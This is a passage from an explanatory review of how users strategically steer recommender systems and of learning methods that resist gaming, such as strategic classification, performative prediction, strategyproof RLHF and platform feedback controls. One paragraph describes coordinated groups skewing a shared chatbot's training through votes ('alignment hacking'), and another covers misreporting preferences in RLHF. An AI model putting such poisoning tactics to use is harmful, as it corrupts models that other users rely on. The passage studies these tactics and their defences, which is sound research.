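Recommendations for other listeners got only slightly worse. Even when the group controlled more than 3 percent of playlists, the new song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15 percent of the cases where the model recommended it, and the losses didn't fall on any particular artist. The test used stored playlists, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have listened to the song or how a platform would react if it noticed the pattern.

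Adding one song to a playlist takes a fan almost no effort, which helps with recruitment. But people who stay out of a campaign often benefit from it anyway. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces this problem to economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. In Hardt and colleagues' model, if non-members receive a share γ of the benefit S, a self-interested person joins only when (1 − γ)S is greater than what they give up by taking part. If non-members get 95 percent of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when what the person gives up is worth less than 5 percent of S. Majority users who boost a niche item for others get no direct benefit, so Fedorova and colleagues have to assume that these users care at least slightly about the minority.

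### The same lever in other hands

Brigading is the use of coordinated votes, ratings or reports to push content up or down, often to harass someone or bury their work. The methods a group uses to promote a neglected author can also be used for brigading. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could use their strategy to become even more dominant, and that one person with many playlists could imitate a group.

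One reasonable way to tell a rescue from a brigade is to ask whether the people shown the boosted item want it. The single booster in the toy example passes this test because the minority users did like the niche item. A platform can't tell this from the boosted ratings, but it can show the item to a few more people and watch what they do. Brigades that bury content are harder to catch this way, since an item that nobody sees gets no responses that could show people like it.

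*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) found that opposing campaigns can interfere badly with each other. Two groups that each controlled a résumé classifier almost perfectly when acting alone could fall to about 25 percent success when both acted at once. In the paper's experiments with film ratings, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members were, which suggests that a minority would be at a disadvantage against a larger hostile group.

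Theorists have begun to study such contests. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) analyses how the result depends on the groups' sizes and how compatible their goals are. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on success that a group can calculate even if it knows only part of what the others are doing.

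Coordinated action matters more when many people share one model. A chatbot trained on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes may give much the same answers to everyone, so a coordinated group could change the answers given to people with quite different tastes. Fedorova and colleagues raise this possibility when they describe their Goodreads result as a kind of collective "alignment hacking". Their model learned from altered reading histories rather than votes, so the result is only suggestive. If Hardt and colleagues' theory also applies to votes, a group could most easily change answers on subjects where few other people vote.

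A developer could protect a shared model by giving less weight to patterns that come from only a few people. That would weaken small brigades, but the same weighting caused the recommender in the toy example to lose the minority's taste.

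## Learning methods that allow for strategic users

Computer scientists and economists have developed learning methods that allow for people who choose their signals strategically, mostly for decisions such as lending and school admissions. A platform can't correct for strategy using its logs alone, because populations with different tastes can produce the same log. Each method therefore needs extra information, such as an estimate of how hard a signal is to change. How useful a method is for a recommender depends largely on whether a platform could get that information.

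### Anticipating the best response

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their data to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that considers how many books applicants have at home, because children from homes with more books tend to do better. Parents who find out can fill the attic with unread books.

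The paper treats this as a game. The designer publishes a classifier f, which gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Someone whose true data are x can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses

best response to f = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people change their data only if this gets them accepted and they lose less than 2 by making the change. The designer knows this and picks the classifier whose decisions will most often be correct for people's original data.

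Suppose the school wants children whose homes had more than 100 books to begin with, and each extra book costs a family 0.05. No family will buy 40 books, because that would cost 2. The school can therefore require 140. A family that started with 101 books buys 39 more and gets in, while a family that started with 100 buys none. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their families have to buy useless books to show that they qualify.

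Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can rewrite their messages, but some changes hurt them. For example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. A classifier that accounted for how much each change would hurt the spammer was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and when the estimates of that harm were somewhat wrong.

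Finding the best classifier can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for cases like the books, where each state has a price that doesn't depend on how a person reached it. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can always find even a classifier that small changes wouldn't improve.

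A more basic problem for recommenders is that the method starts from honest examples and accounts for gaming only after the classifier is in use, whereas a recommender's training data already include any steering by its users. The school's applicants also all want the same answer, unlike people using a feed.

### Users who want correct predictions

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, extend the model to people who want the system to be right about them. They name recommenders and search engines as examples. In one version, a user remembers some items and knows which ones they liked. The user then adjusts their profile from x to x′ to maximize

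share of remembered items that the system gets right − ½ c(x, x′).

For instance, suppose a user remembers ten films and the system currently gets six right. If changing their profile would bring that to nine, the share it gets right rises by 0.3, so the change is worth making if it costs less than 0.6. The adjustment combines the system's data on many other people with the user's small amount of data about their own tastes.

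A platform can't simply train a standard classifier on these adjusted profiles. Engineers often penalize a classifier for examples that lie close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", because a wide margin around it usually helps the classifier handle new cases. But each change to a profile takes effort, so users stop as soon as the prediction is right, which leaves even those with clear tastes at the boundary. Levanon and Rosenfeld show that the usual penalty then works badly, and derive one that accounts for users' adjustments when measuring the margin.

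The new method worked well on a real fashion dataset, but with simulated user responses. The researchers also assumed that the system knows, during training, which past experiences each user relies on. A platform could collect this information by asking a sample of users, but its log doesn't contain it. The log also doesn't record how much effort it takes to change a profile.

Levanon and Rosenfeld conclude that when a platform and its users want the same thing, the platform should explain its model clearly, so that users' adjustments do as much good as possible. This differs from the usual advice in lending, which is to keep the model secret, and it is less helpful to a platform that wants longer sessions than its users do.

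### Retraining until the data settle

Platforms already respond to changes in behaviour by retraining their models on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when this works. Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying a model changes the data it is later trained on. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it. In the notation of *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), D(θ) is the data that arise when the platform uses model θ, and a stable model satisfies

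θ_stable = the θ that minimizes the expected error on data from D(θ_stable).

Suppose a user clicks on 60 percent of cat videos when these are rare, but clicks less as they fill the feed:

click rate = 0.6 − 0.5 × cats' share of the feed.

Each week, the platform sets the share of cat videos to the last click rate it observed for them. The share starts near zero, moves to 60, 30, 45 and 37.5 percent, and eventually settles at 40 percent. The user then clicks on 40 percent of cat videos, as the platform predicts, so retraining no longer changes the share.

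The platform observed the user's taste of 0.6 in the first week, but retraining then moved its estimate away from that to the stable figure. Whether this matters depends on whether the click rate fell because the user was steering or just getting bored with cats. The retrained model fits both users' histories equally well, but the two would behave differently if the platform now fixed the cats' share at one half, regardless of clicks. A steering user who knew this would go back to clicking on 60 percent, while a bored user would click on 35 percent.

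Retraining may also fail to settle. If the user reacted twice as strongly, so that the click rate was 0.6 minus the cats' full share, the feed would alternate between almost no cats and 60 percent. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining does converge, to a model whose error is close to the lowest possible. Roughly, people's behaviour must not change too sharply when the model changes. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out, such smoothness assumptions replace assumptions about what people want. This makes the approach easy to apply to a recommender, but it also means the approach can't distinguish a user who is steering the feed from one who is bored.

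In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a case in which retraining failed. They trained a linear rule on three behaviours, the most informative of which was also the easiest to fake. Half the simulated people found faking ten times as easy as the other half did. The rule's average squared error was 0.25 when nobody faked their behaviour and about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next round raised it back to 4,200, and the rule was still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. Each new rule fitted the latest data well, so an engineer who tested it only on those data would have expected it to work.

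The researchers chose this example to show a large effect. Retraining can converge with other numbers, or if the model trains on all past data instead of only the latest round.

### Giving less weight to signals that are easy to change

Even when retraining converges, a designer may be able to do better. Frankel and Kartik (2019) argue in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the designer should rely on the data less than the data seem to justify.

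One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by their text. A website has a natural score η, which reflects how relevant it is, and a gaming ability γ. If the search engine gives the observed score x a weight of β, the website raises its score to

x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general. The search engine ranks by βx plus a constant, and wants the result to be as close as possible to η. A higher weight makes more use of the data but also gives websites more reason to distort them.

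Suppose m = 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1. The mean squared error is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from using the data too little, and the second from gaming.

| How the search engine chooses the weight | Weight | Error with gaming | Error if nobody games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Retrains until the weight is stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
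| Allows for the effect of the weight on gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.68 fits the current data best, so a slightly lower weight fits almost as well. It also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. The gain is modest here, and the company keeps it only if it doesn't switch to the weight that best fits the new data. At 0.59, the data are distorted less by gaming, so a new regression would give 0.74. A company that adopted that weight and kept retraining would end up back at 0.68.

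The argument depends on some websites being better at gaming than others. If every website raised its score by the same amount, the search engine could subtract that amount and lose nothing. The best weight also depends on how gaming relates to relevance, and it can even be above 1 when the least relevant websites game the most.

A feed may have reason to give likes less weight, since people in the music-player experiment changed their likes more readily than their listening time. But if the people who love a song are the most willing to press a button for it, the extra presses carry information that a lower weight would waste. To choose the weight, a platform would need to know who responds to the incentive as well as how much they respond.

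### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a method of this kind on people, with real money at stake. They built a phone app like those of Kenyan lenders, who use records of calls, texts and other activity to decide how much credit to offer. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them. In all, 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it.

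In the experiment's control weeks, pay didn't depend on behaviour, so the researchers could record how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which let the researchers measure how easily people could change each behaviour. In later weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the user as, for instance, a high earner.

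In the researchers' model, a person's behaviour changes by the reward for each extra action divided by a cost c:

new behaviour = natural behaviour + β / c.

They estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. The standard rule for guessing income added 0.625 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. According to the formula, a typical person who knew this would make about one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule uses weights chosen to predict best after such changes. It kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty for each text to 0.107 cents, which should reduce the change to three fewer texts a week.

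The researchers randomly assigned people to the standard or the robust rule, and told them either the exact formula or only what the app was meant to predict. The table gives the typical error in the payments, in dollars a week, for all the characteristics combined.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody games (calculated from control weeks) | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| People don't know the formula | 3.78 | 3.71 |
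| People know the formula, as the model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| People know the formula, as it turned out | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. Replacing it with a robust rule that people also knew raised the error by only 9.3 percent. When nobody gamed, the robust rule had about 2 percent more error than the standard rule, but this gap can be much larger. In the simulation where retraining failed, the robust rule had an error of 6.9 with gaming and 7.3 on honest data, compared with 0.25 for the standard rule on honest data.

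People's manipulation reduced the standard rule's performance much less than the model had predicted. The robust rule still performed clearly better than the standard rule across all the characteristics together, but for income alone the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both rules also made poor predictions. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, and the typical error was as large as the typical payment.

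When people didn't know the formula, the two rules performed about equally well. People tried to act like high earners but often guessed wrong, and over 60 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the app's incentives. Most feed users don't know the formula either and rely on folk theories. A robust rule might therefore help a recommender little at first, although people who use an app for years have more time to learn what works than these participants had.

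The researchers had two advantages that a recommender usually lacks. They knew people's incomes from a survey, so they could check the app's guesses. A platform would need some separate measure of taste, such as ratings that it promised never to use for recommendations. The researchers also varied the rewards at random. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the paper, explains in its online appendix how to apply the method where people have already adapted to an existing rule, as they have on any established platform. The method still requires random changes to every signal in the rule, and the results depend more on the model's assumptions because nobody's natural behaviour is visible.

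Asking people to predict responses is cheaper than measuring them, but less accurate. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would react to the payments. They predicted the differences between behaviours fairly well but overestimated how easy manipulation would be. The 2026 appendix reports a test with costs based on hypothetical questions. These costs would have produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did for income, but no improvement for intelligence.

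### Rules that reward honesty

A designer can look for a rule that gives people no reason to distort their data, instead of predicting how they will distort it. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) shows that a recommender can give users a reason to distort their data even when it is designed only to please them.

The problem arises when a system ignores a characteristic unless it seems to make a big enough difference. Statisticians do this to avoid reading too much into small samples. As an invented example, suppose a news site decides how many sports stories to show each reader, and can see from a cookie whether the reader has visited a football site. Visitors want 11 stories and non-visitors want 10. The site doesn't know this and has data on only one other visitor and one other non-visitor. Its measurements of how many stories they want are one too low three times in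 four and three too high one time in four, so they are right on average. The site uses the cookie only if the two readers appear to differ by at least four stories.

That happens only when the visitor's measurement is too high, at 14, and the non-visitor's is too low, at 9. A football fan who keeps the cookie then gets 14 stories, three too many, while a fan who deletes it gets 9, only two too few. In every other case, the site ignores the cookie and shows both kinds of reader the same number. Deleting the cookie therefore sometimes helps the fan and never hurts, even though the site is trying to give them exactly what they want.

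Neither noise nor selection causes this by itself. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, honesty is always best if the measurements are exact, if the system uses the characteristic regardless of the data, or if errors in both directions are equally likely. If errors are more likely in one direction, the problem can persist even in large samples.

This model fits recommenders better than the school example does, because the user and the system share an objective. But it has only one yes-or-no characteristic and two observations, and large recommenders don't usually select variables this way. To know whether users benefit from being honest on its service, a platform would have to know how the errors in its data are distributed. The log doesn't show those errors, because it contains the measurements but not the true preferences.

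Other work deals with people who want to influence a shared result. Eliaz and Spiegler mention a paper by Caragiannis and colleagues on estimating an average when everyone wants the estimate to be close to their own value. Suppose three people want a chatbot's answers to be 200, 400 and 900 words long. If the developer uses the mean, which is 500, the third person can claim to want 2,100 words and get 900. If the developer uses the median, which is 400, exaggerating achieves nothing. The third person could change the result only by asking for fewer than 400 words, which would move it further from 900.

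*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to the training of language models. Developers often show people pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer, so someone could misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own views. The paper's method estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median of the estimates and chooses the model's behaviour cautiously, to allow for errors. The paper proves that, with high probability, one person's gain from misreporting is at most of the order of

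κ √(d/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons the person made, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and κ is larger when the comparisons cover some kinds of answer poorly. Making four times as many comparisons therefore halves the limit.

The method works without information about what people want or how hard it is for them to lie, which is a great advantage over methods that have to estimate that difficulty. But it needs broad data from each person, and a feed's log tends to be narrow because the algorithm has already chosen what the person sees. The guarantee also applies only to one person acting while everyone else's answers stay the same, so it doesn't by itself cover an organized campaign.

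A median also makes sense only when people share the result. If a platform used it for individual feeds, everyone would get the same feed, and people with unusual tastes would have no influence on it. A median suits a chatbot that gives everyone similar answers better than a recommender that personalizes results.

### Treating users as teachers

Someone who skips a video to improve their feed is trying to teach the recommender. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models this situation as a person and a robot sharing a goal that only the person knows. The person may act less efficiently to make the goal clear, and the robot can take this into account.

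To update its estimate of a person's taste by Bayes' rule, a system needs to know how likely people with different tastes are to give each response. A literal system assumes that the person is naive, while a system that expects the person to teach it assumes that they chose the response for what it would convey.

Suppose a listener is equally likely to be a jazz fan or not, and the system plays them a jazz song. A naive fan replays it 30 percent of the time, and a fan who is trying to teach the system replays it 90 percent of the time. Someone who isn't a fan replays it 5 percent of the time, whether they are naive or teaching.

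| What the listener does | Literal system's estimate that they are a fan | Estimate by a system that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Replays the song | 86 percent | 95 percent |
| Plays it once | 42 percent | 10 percent |

The two systems make nearly the same inference when the listener replays the song, but very different ones when the listener plays it only once. The system designed to assume that listeners are teaching it interprets the missing replay as a deliberate signal against jazz. Naive jazz fans play the song only once 70 percent of the time, and the system would then stop playing them jazz.

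*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* found the same asymmetry in simulations. When real people were supposed to be teaching, a robot that took their actions literally did better than one that expected them to teach. The paper attributes this to people sometimes just pursuing the goal even when they are trying to teach.

Feed users probably teach the algorithm much less consistently than people asked to do so by researchers. If one TikTok response in thousands is deliberate, a system that treated every skip as an attempt to teach it would be wrong nearly all the time, so taking watch time literally seems sensible. Users who choose "Not interested" are more likely to be teaching, because that option has few other uses.

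A platform could also mix the two readings. If it assumed that a tenth of the jazz fans were teaching, its estimate for a listener who played the song once would be 40 percent, close to the 42 percent from the literal reading. But the platform can't tell from the log what share of people are teaching, or what they think the system notices. A fan who is teaching but believes that only the like button counts may press it and play the song only once.

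## Interfaces and promises that make honest signals worthwhile

A platform whose users game one signal can switch to another. Cen and colleagues describe how this might happen at Facebook. The company notices that people choose their likes to influence what it shows them, so it starts tracking how long they pause on each post, which looks like an honest by-product of reading. Users find out and begin to manage how they scroll. Facebook then needs another signal, and users trust the company a little less each time this happens.

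Some TikTok users already swipe quickly or replay videos to influence their feeds. Watch time is still harder to game than likes, because pressing a button takes almost no effort, while skipping an enjoyable video means missing it. In the music-player experiment, people's likes changed much more clearly than their listening times. The drawback is that users who do game watch time have to give up things they would have enjoyed or sit through things they don't.

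Cen and colleagues suggest removing the reason to game instead.

### Trustworthy algorithms

They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it meets two conditions. Users must gain nothing in the long run from being strategic, and a naive user's average payoff must be at least κ:

payoff(naive) ≥ payoff(strategic) and payoff(naive) ≥ κ.

The second condition rules out useless feeds. If YouTube recommended only videos that everyone dislikes, users couldn't gain by gaming it, but they wouldn't want to use it either.

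The ten-film example illustrates the definition. Its user likes four of the horror films and one comedy. The payoffs below are averages per recommendation and exclude the few films that the platform picks at random.

| Feed | Honest user's payoff | Best payoff from strategy | Trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from clicks, using three crude user models | 0.5 | 0.8 | No |
| Always half horror, half comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | For κ up to 0.5 |
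| Only films the user dislikes | 0 | 0 | Only for κ of 0 or less |
| Whichever genre the user picks from a menu | 0.8 | 0.8 | For κ up to 0.8 |

The menu is a simple version of Cen and colleagues' first proposal, which is to offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalized, chronological and trending feeds. A user who has picked horror has no reason to hide that they like a particular comedy. If that comedy turns up at random, they click on it, and the log correctly records their preference.

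A menu also helps people whose wishes change. Someone may want junk videos in one mood and healthier ones in another, and some people reportedly keep two YouTube accounts for this reason. Cen and colleagues think letting people choose is more reliable than having the platform guess their mood.

Adding options doesn't always help, though. If the platform kept its original feed and added the half-and-half one, the user would still do best by gaming the original. The options also have to be separate, because if what someone watches in a "junk" feed affects their main feed, they have reason to be careful in both. Outsiders can supply some of the options where a network allows it. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and adjust.

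Cen and colleagues also propose giving users better ways to complain. Someone who keeps reporting bad recommendations shows the platform that its user models don't fit that person, and may also show how to improve the models. This works only if giving feedback takes little effort and the platform uses it well. Cen and colleagues leave the design of such channels to future work, and concede that some platforms have little reason to earn trust, for instance because their users are unlikely to leave.

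### Protecting a minority's recommendations

In Haupt and colleagues' model, minority users exaggerate what sets them apart so that the platform will recognize them. The researchers propose three remedies.

A platform can treat a minority as larger than it is, for example by duplicating its members' records in the training data. The platform then needs less evidence to infer that someone may belong to the minority. In the example of the 5 percent minority, members watched even niche videos they disliked. If the platform treats them as 10 percent of users, it recommends mainstream videos instead of majority-preferred ones whenever a record is unclear. Minority users can then watch honestly, and each one's total payoff rises from 1.08 to 2.40, while each majority user's falls from 2.63 to 2.49. Because the majority is 19 times as large, the average across all users also falls, from 2.56 to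 2.49. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy can reduce total welfare.

Treating a minority as larger than it is can also backfire on the minority. If the platform treated a 40 percent minority as 45 percent, the group would pass the threshold of about 44 percent, above which its members can gain by skipping mainstream videos.

Another remedy is an automatic private mode, in which the platform tells users that watching certain content, such as mainstream videos, won't affect their recommendations. Users then have no strategic reason to avoid that content, but the platform loses evidence about their preferences. Haupt and colleagues expect minority users to enjoy the cold start more but get worse recommendations afterwards. In the example with a 45 percent minority, the result depends on exactly what the platform promises.

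| What the platform does with views of mainstream videos | Minority user's total | Majority user's total |
|---|---|---|
| Uses them to personalize feeds (no private mode) | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| Counts them in total, but ignores them when choosing a person's feed | 2.40 | 2.49 |
| Doesn't record them at all | 1.08 | 2.63 |

If the platform still counts private-mode views in aggregate, it learns that almost everyone likes mainstream videos and can recommend them when a user's record is unclear. If it records nothing, it has no evidence that anyone likes mainstream videos, so it falls back on videos the majority prefers. This stricter promise protects privacy better, but it leaves minority users, whom it was meant to help, much worse off than with no private mode.

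The paper's general argument that such promises can't lead to worse outcomes also relies on the false assumption that taking options away from a player never creates new equilibria. Removing an option can make an outcome stable if the player would otherwise have used that option to deviate from it.

Haupt and colleagues' remaining proposal is to choose more informative videos for the cold start. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another like a video. If people watch what they like, a viewing multiplies the odds that the viewer belongs to the first group by nine. For a video that 60 and 40 percent like, it multiplies them by only 1.5. With more informative videos, the recommender makes fewer mistakes, so users have less to correct by exaggerating. But many people dislike the videos that divide groups this way, and the mainstream videos that almost everyone likes reveal little.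 The proof that informative videos improve recommendations also assumes that users watch honestly.

### Telling the algorithm in words

Over the past two years, platforms have added more direct ways for users to say what they want. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people the topics the system has inferred they like, and lets them add or remove some. Recommenders have long represented posts as coordinates, which users can't read. In a post reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explains that language models can now describe a cluster of similar posts in ordinary language, such as "men's fashion".

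Meta announced a Facebook version on October 13, 2026. Users can edit the list of topics or describe what they want in a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Facebook may also ask follow-up questions about what they did or didn't like (Сизов, 2026, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*). On Threads, people can write "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post, and others can repost it to apply the same request to their own feeds (Meta, 2026).

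The limits of these controls matter as much as the controls themselves. Some of the limits in the table come from *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), and others from *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), an essay by a researcher who studies news recommenders.

| Control | What users can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Your Algorithm (October 2026) | Edit inferred topics or write a request | Added topics get extra weight only for a limited period (Hutchinson) |
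| Instagram, Your Algorithm (Reels from December 2025, Feed and Explore from June 2026) | Add or remove topics | Works by topic, so it may miss a dislike of a style or a source |
| Instagram, recommendations reset (announced November 2024) | Start again with fresh recommendations | Later behaviour personalizes the feed again (Trattner) |
| TikTok, Manage Topics and keyword filters | Adjust topics and filter out words | Topic controls don't remove a subject entirely (Trattner) |
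| Threads, Dear Algo (February 2026) | Ask for more or less of something in a public post | Lasts three days (Meta) |

YouTube has also expanded its topic selections and watch history resets, according to Houghton (2026), in *Fans Now Control Their Feeds*.

A control that expires soon can make it easier for users to be honest about what they want. Someone curious about podcasts can ask Threads for them without fearing that podcasts will fill the feed for months. The expiry is a nuisance, though, for someone trying to get rid of a topic.

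### When a request conflicts with behaviour

Platforms usually treat a request as one more piece of evidence. The best-documented example is Facebook's pair of "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, introduced in 2022 and since renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) explains that someone might press them once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Engineers therefore first trained a model to predict likes and shares, which are plentiful, and then adjusted it using the rarer button presses. The model predicts which of the two buttons a person would press for any post, even if that person has never pressed either.

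This lets the system learn a lot from a few presses, but it also means the system estimates most people's wishes from their ordinary behaviour, including any likes they chose for effect. A press can also be ambiguous. In Meta's example, someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may be tired of cars or of the cousin. Meta also found people who liked a post and then asked for less of the same. Both signals can be sincere, since those people may have seen enough.

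Trattner asks what should happen when later behaviour contradicts a request. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. The person can remove the topic, but if the system treats the removal as just another signal, a few more viewings may cancel it.

Weighing requests against behaviour can also give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose someone wants disaster videos to make up 10 percent of their feed, their viewing history suggests 30 percent, and the platform averages the two. An honest request gets them 20 percent, while asking for none gets them 15, which is closer to what they want. If they exaggerate, the platform records the wrong preference, even though it came from an explicit request.

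Trattner proposes giving some requests a fixed effect. If a user pauses or removes a topic, the platform should apply that choice for the stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, and should explain what it will show instead. Softer requests such as "show less" could still adapt to behaviour. A fixed rule would help someone who is trying to avoid betting videos but watches a few in a weak moment. The platform would respond more slowly to people who had really changed their minds, though they could cancel the request themselves.

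European law requires only part of this. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them, and very large platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Trattner notes that neither rule gives users a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

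### Are stated wishes honest?

Haupt and colleagues argue that platforms can use explicit feedback without worrying about users' strategic behavior. Someone who skips a video to influence their feed loses the enjoyment of watching it, but someone who presses "Not interested" can watch the video first. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan recommends that TikTok users watch a trashy video as often as they like and then tell the app they aren't interested.

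This argument shows that users lose little by giving honest feedback, but they lose just as little by giving false feedback. They will be honest only if the platform responds roughly as they want. A cat lover who expects a request for cat videos to bring nothing else has good reason not to make one, just as they had good reason to skip the cat video. This kind of feedback lets users influence their recommendations without skipping videos they would enjoy, but it doesn't keep the algorithm from overreacting.

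Other people can also influence explicit signals. Houghton advises musicians to ask fans to press "Show More" on their posts, and to run contests that award guest-list places or signed vinyl to fans who prove they have added the artist to their Favorites. A fan who does this for the prize tells the platform little about their taste. If the platform generalizes from button presses to similar users, as Facebook's 2022 model did, the contest could affect strangers' feeds.

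People sometimes ask for what they wish they wanted. A person might ask for documentaries and then scroll past them all. The request is sincere, but it poorly predicts what the person will watch. A public request on Threads may also be less candid, since friends and colleagues can read it. The TikTok users who told Haupt and colleagues that they would watch embarrassing videos in a private mode are unlikely to ask for them in a public post.

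Perhaps few people will make any request. Liu and colleagues found that many YouTube users didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Written requests are easier than changing a settings menu, but people still have to think of making them. As Trattner points out, better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

Users also can't check whether a platform is keeping a promise to ignore data. The theoretical models assume that the platform commits to its rules and that users know them. But a platform could keep its promise and still fail to convince people. Many of the YouTube users Mozilla surveyed, for example, thought that working controls had done nothing. Even users who believed the promise might keep their old habits, as participants in the bargaining experiments seemed to.

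### What happens when a platform asks

The clearest measured benefit of asking users comes from surveys rather than controls. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that Facebook shows in randomly chosen viewing sessions, asking viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 percent of the time.

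Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers from its main ranking system's existing predictions. This raised the figure to 63.2 percent and the share of true matches found from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. Meta added the new model's score to the ranking formula and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings increased by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

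These are large improvements for a mature system, and they suggest that a platform can benefit from asking people what they want. The rise in ratings is partly to be expected, because Meta measured satisfaction with the same question it had trained the model to predict. The rise in engagement doesn't have this problem, but people can engage more without being better off. The results also don't show why the earlier rules did so badly. Some viewers may have been steering their recommendations, others may have watched on impulse, or the rules may have been crude.

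Unlike buttons, random surveys reach people who would never open a menu, and fans can't easily organize a campaign around a question when they don't know who will get it. But respondents who guess that their answers affect their feeds may rate a video lower than it deserves because they have seen enough of its kind. Meta could test for this by telling a random half of respondents that it would not use their answers for recommendations, then comparing the two groups' ratings. Similar ratings would be reassuring only if people believed the promise.
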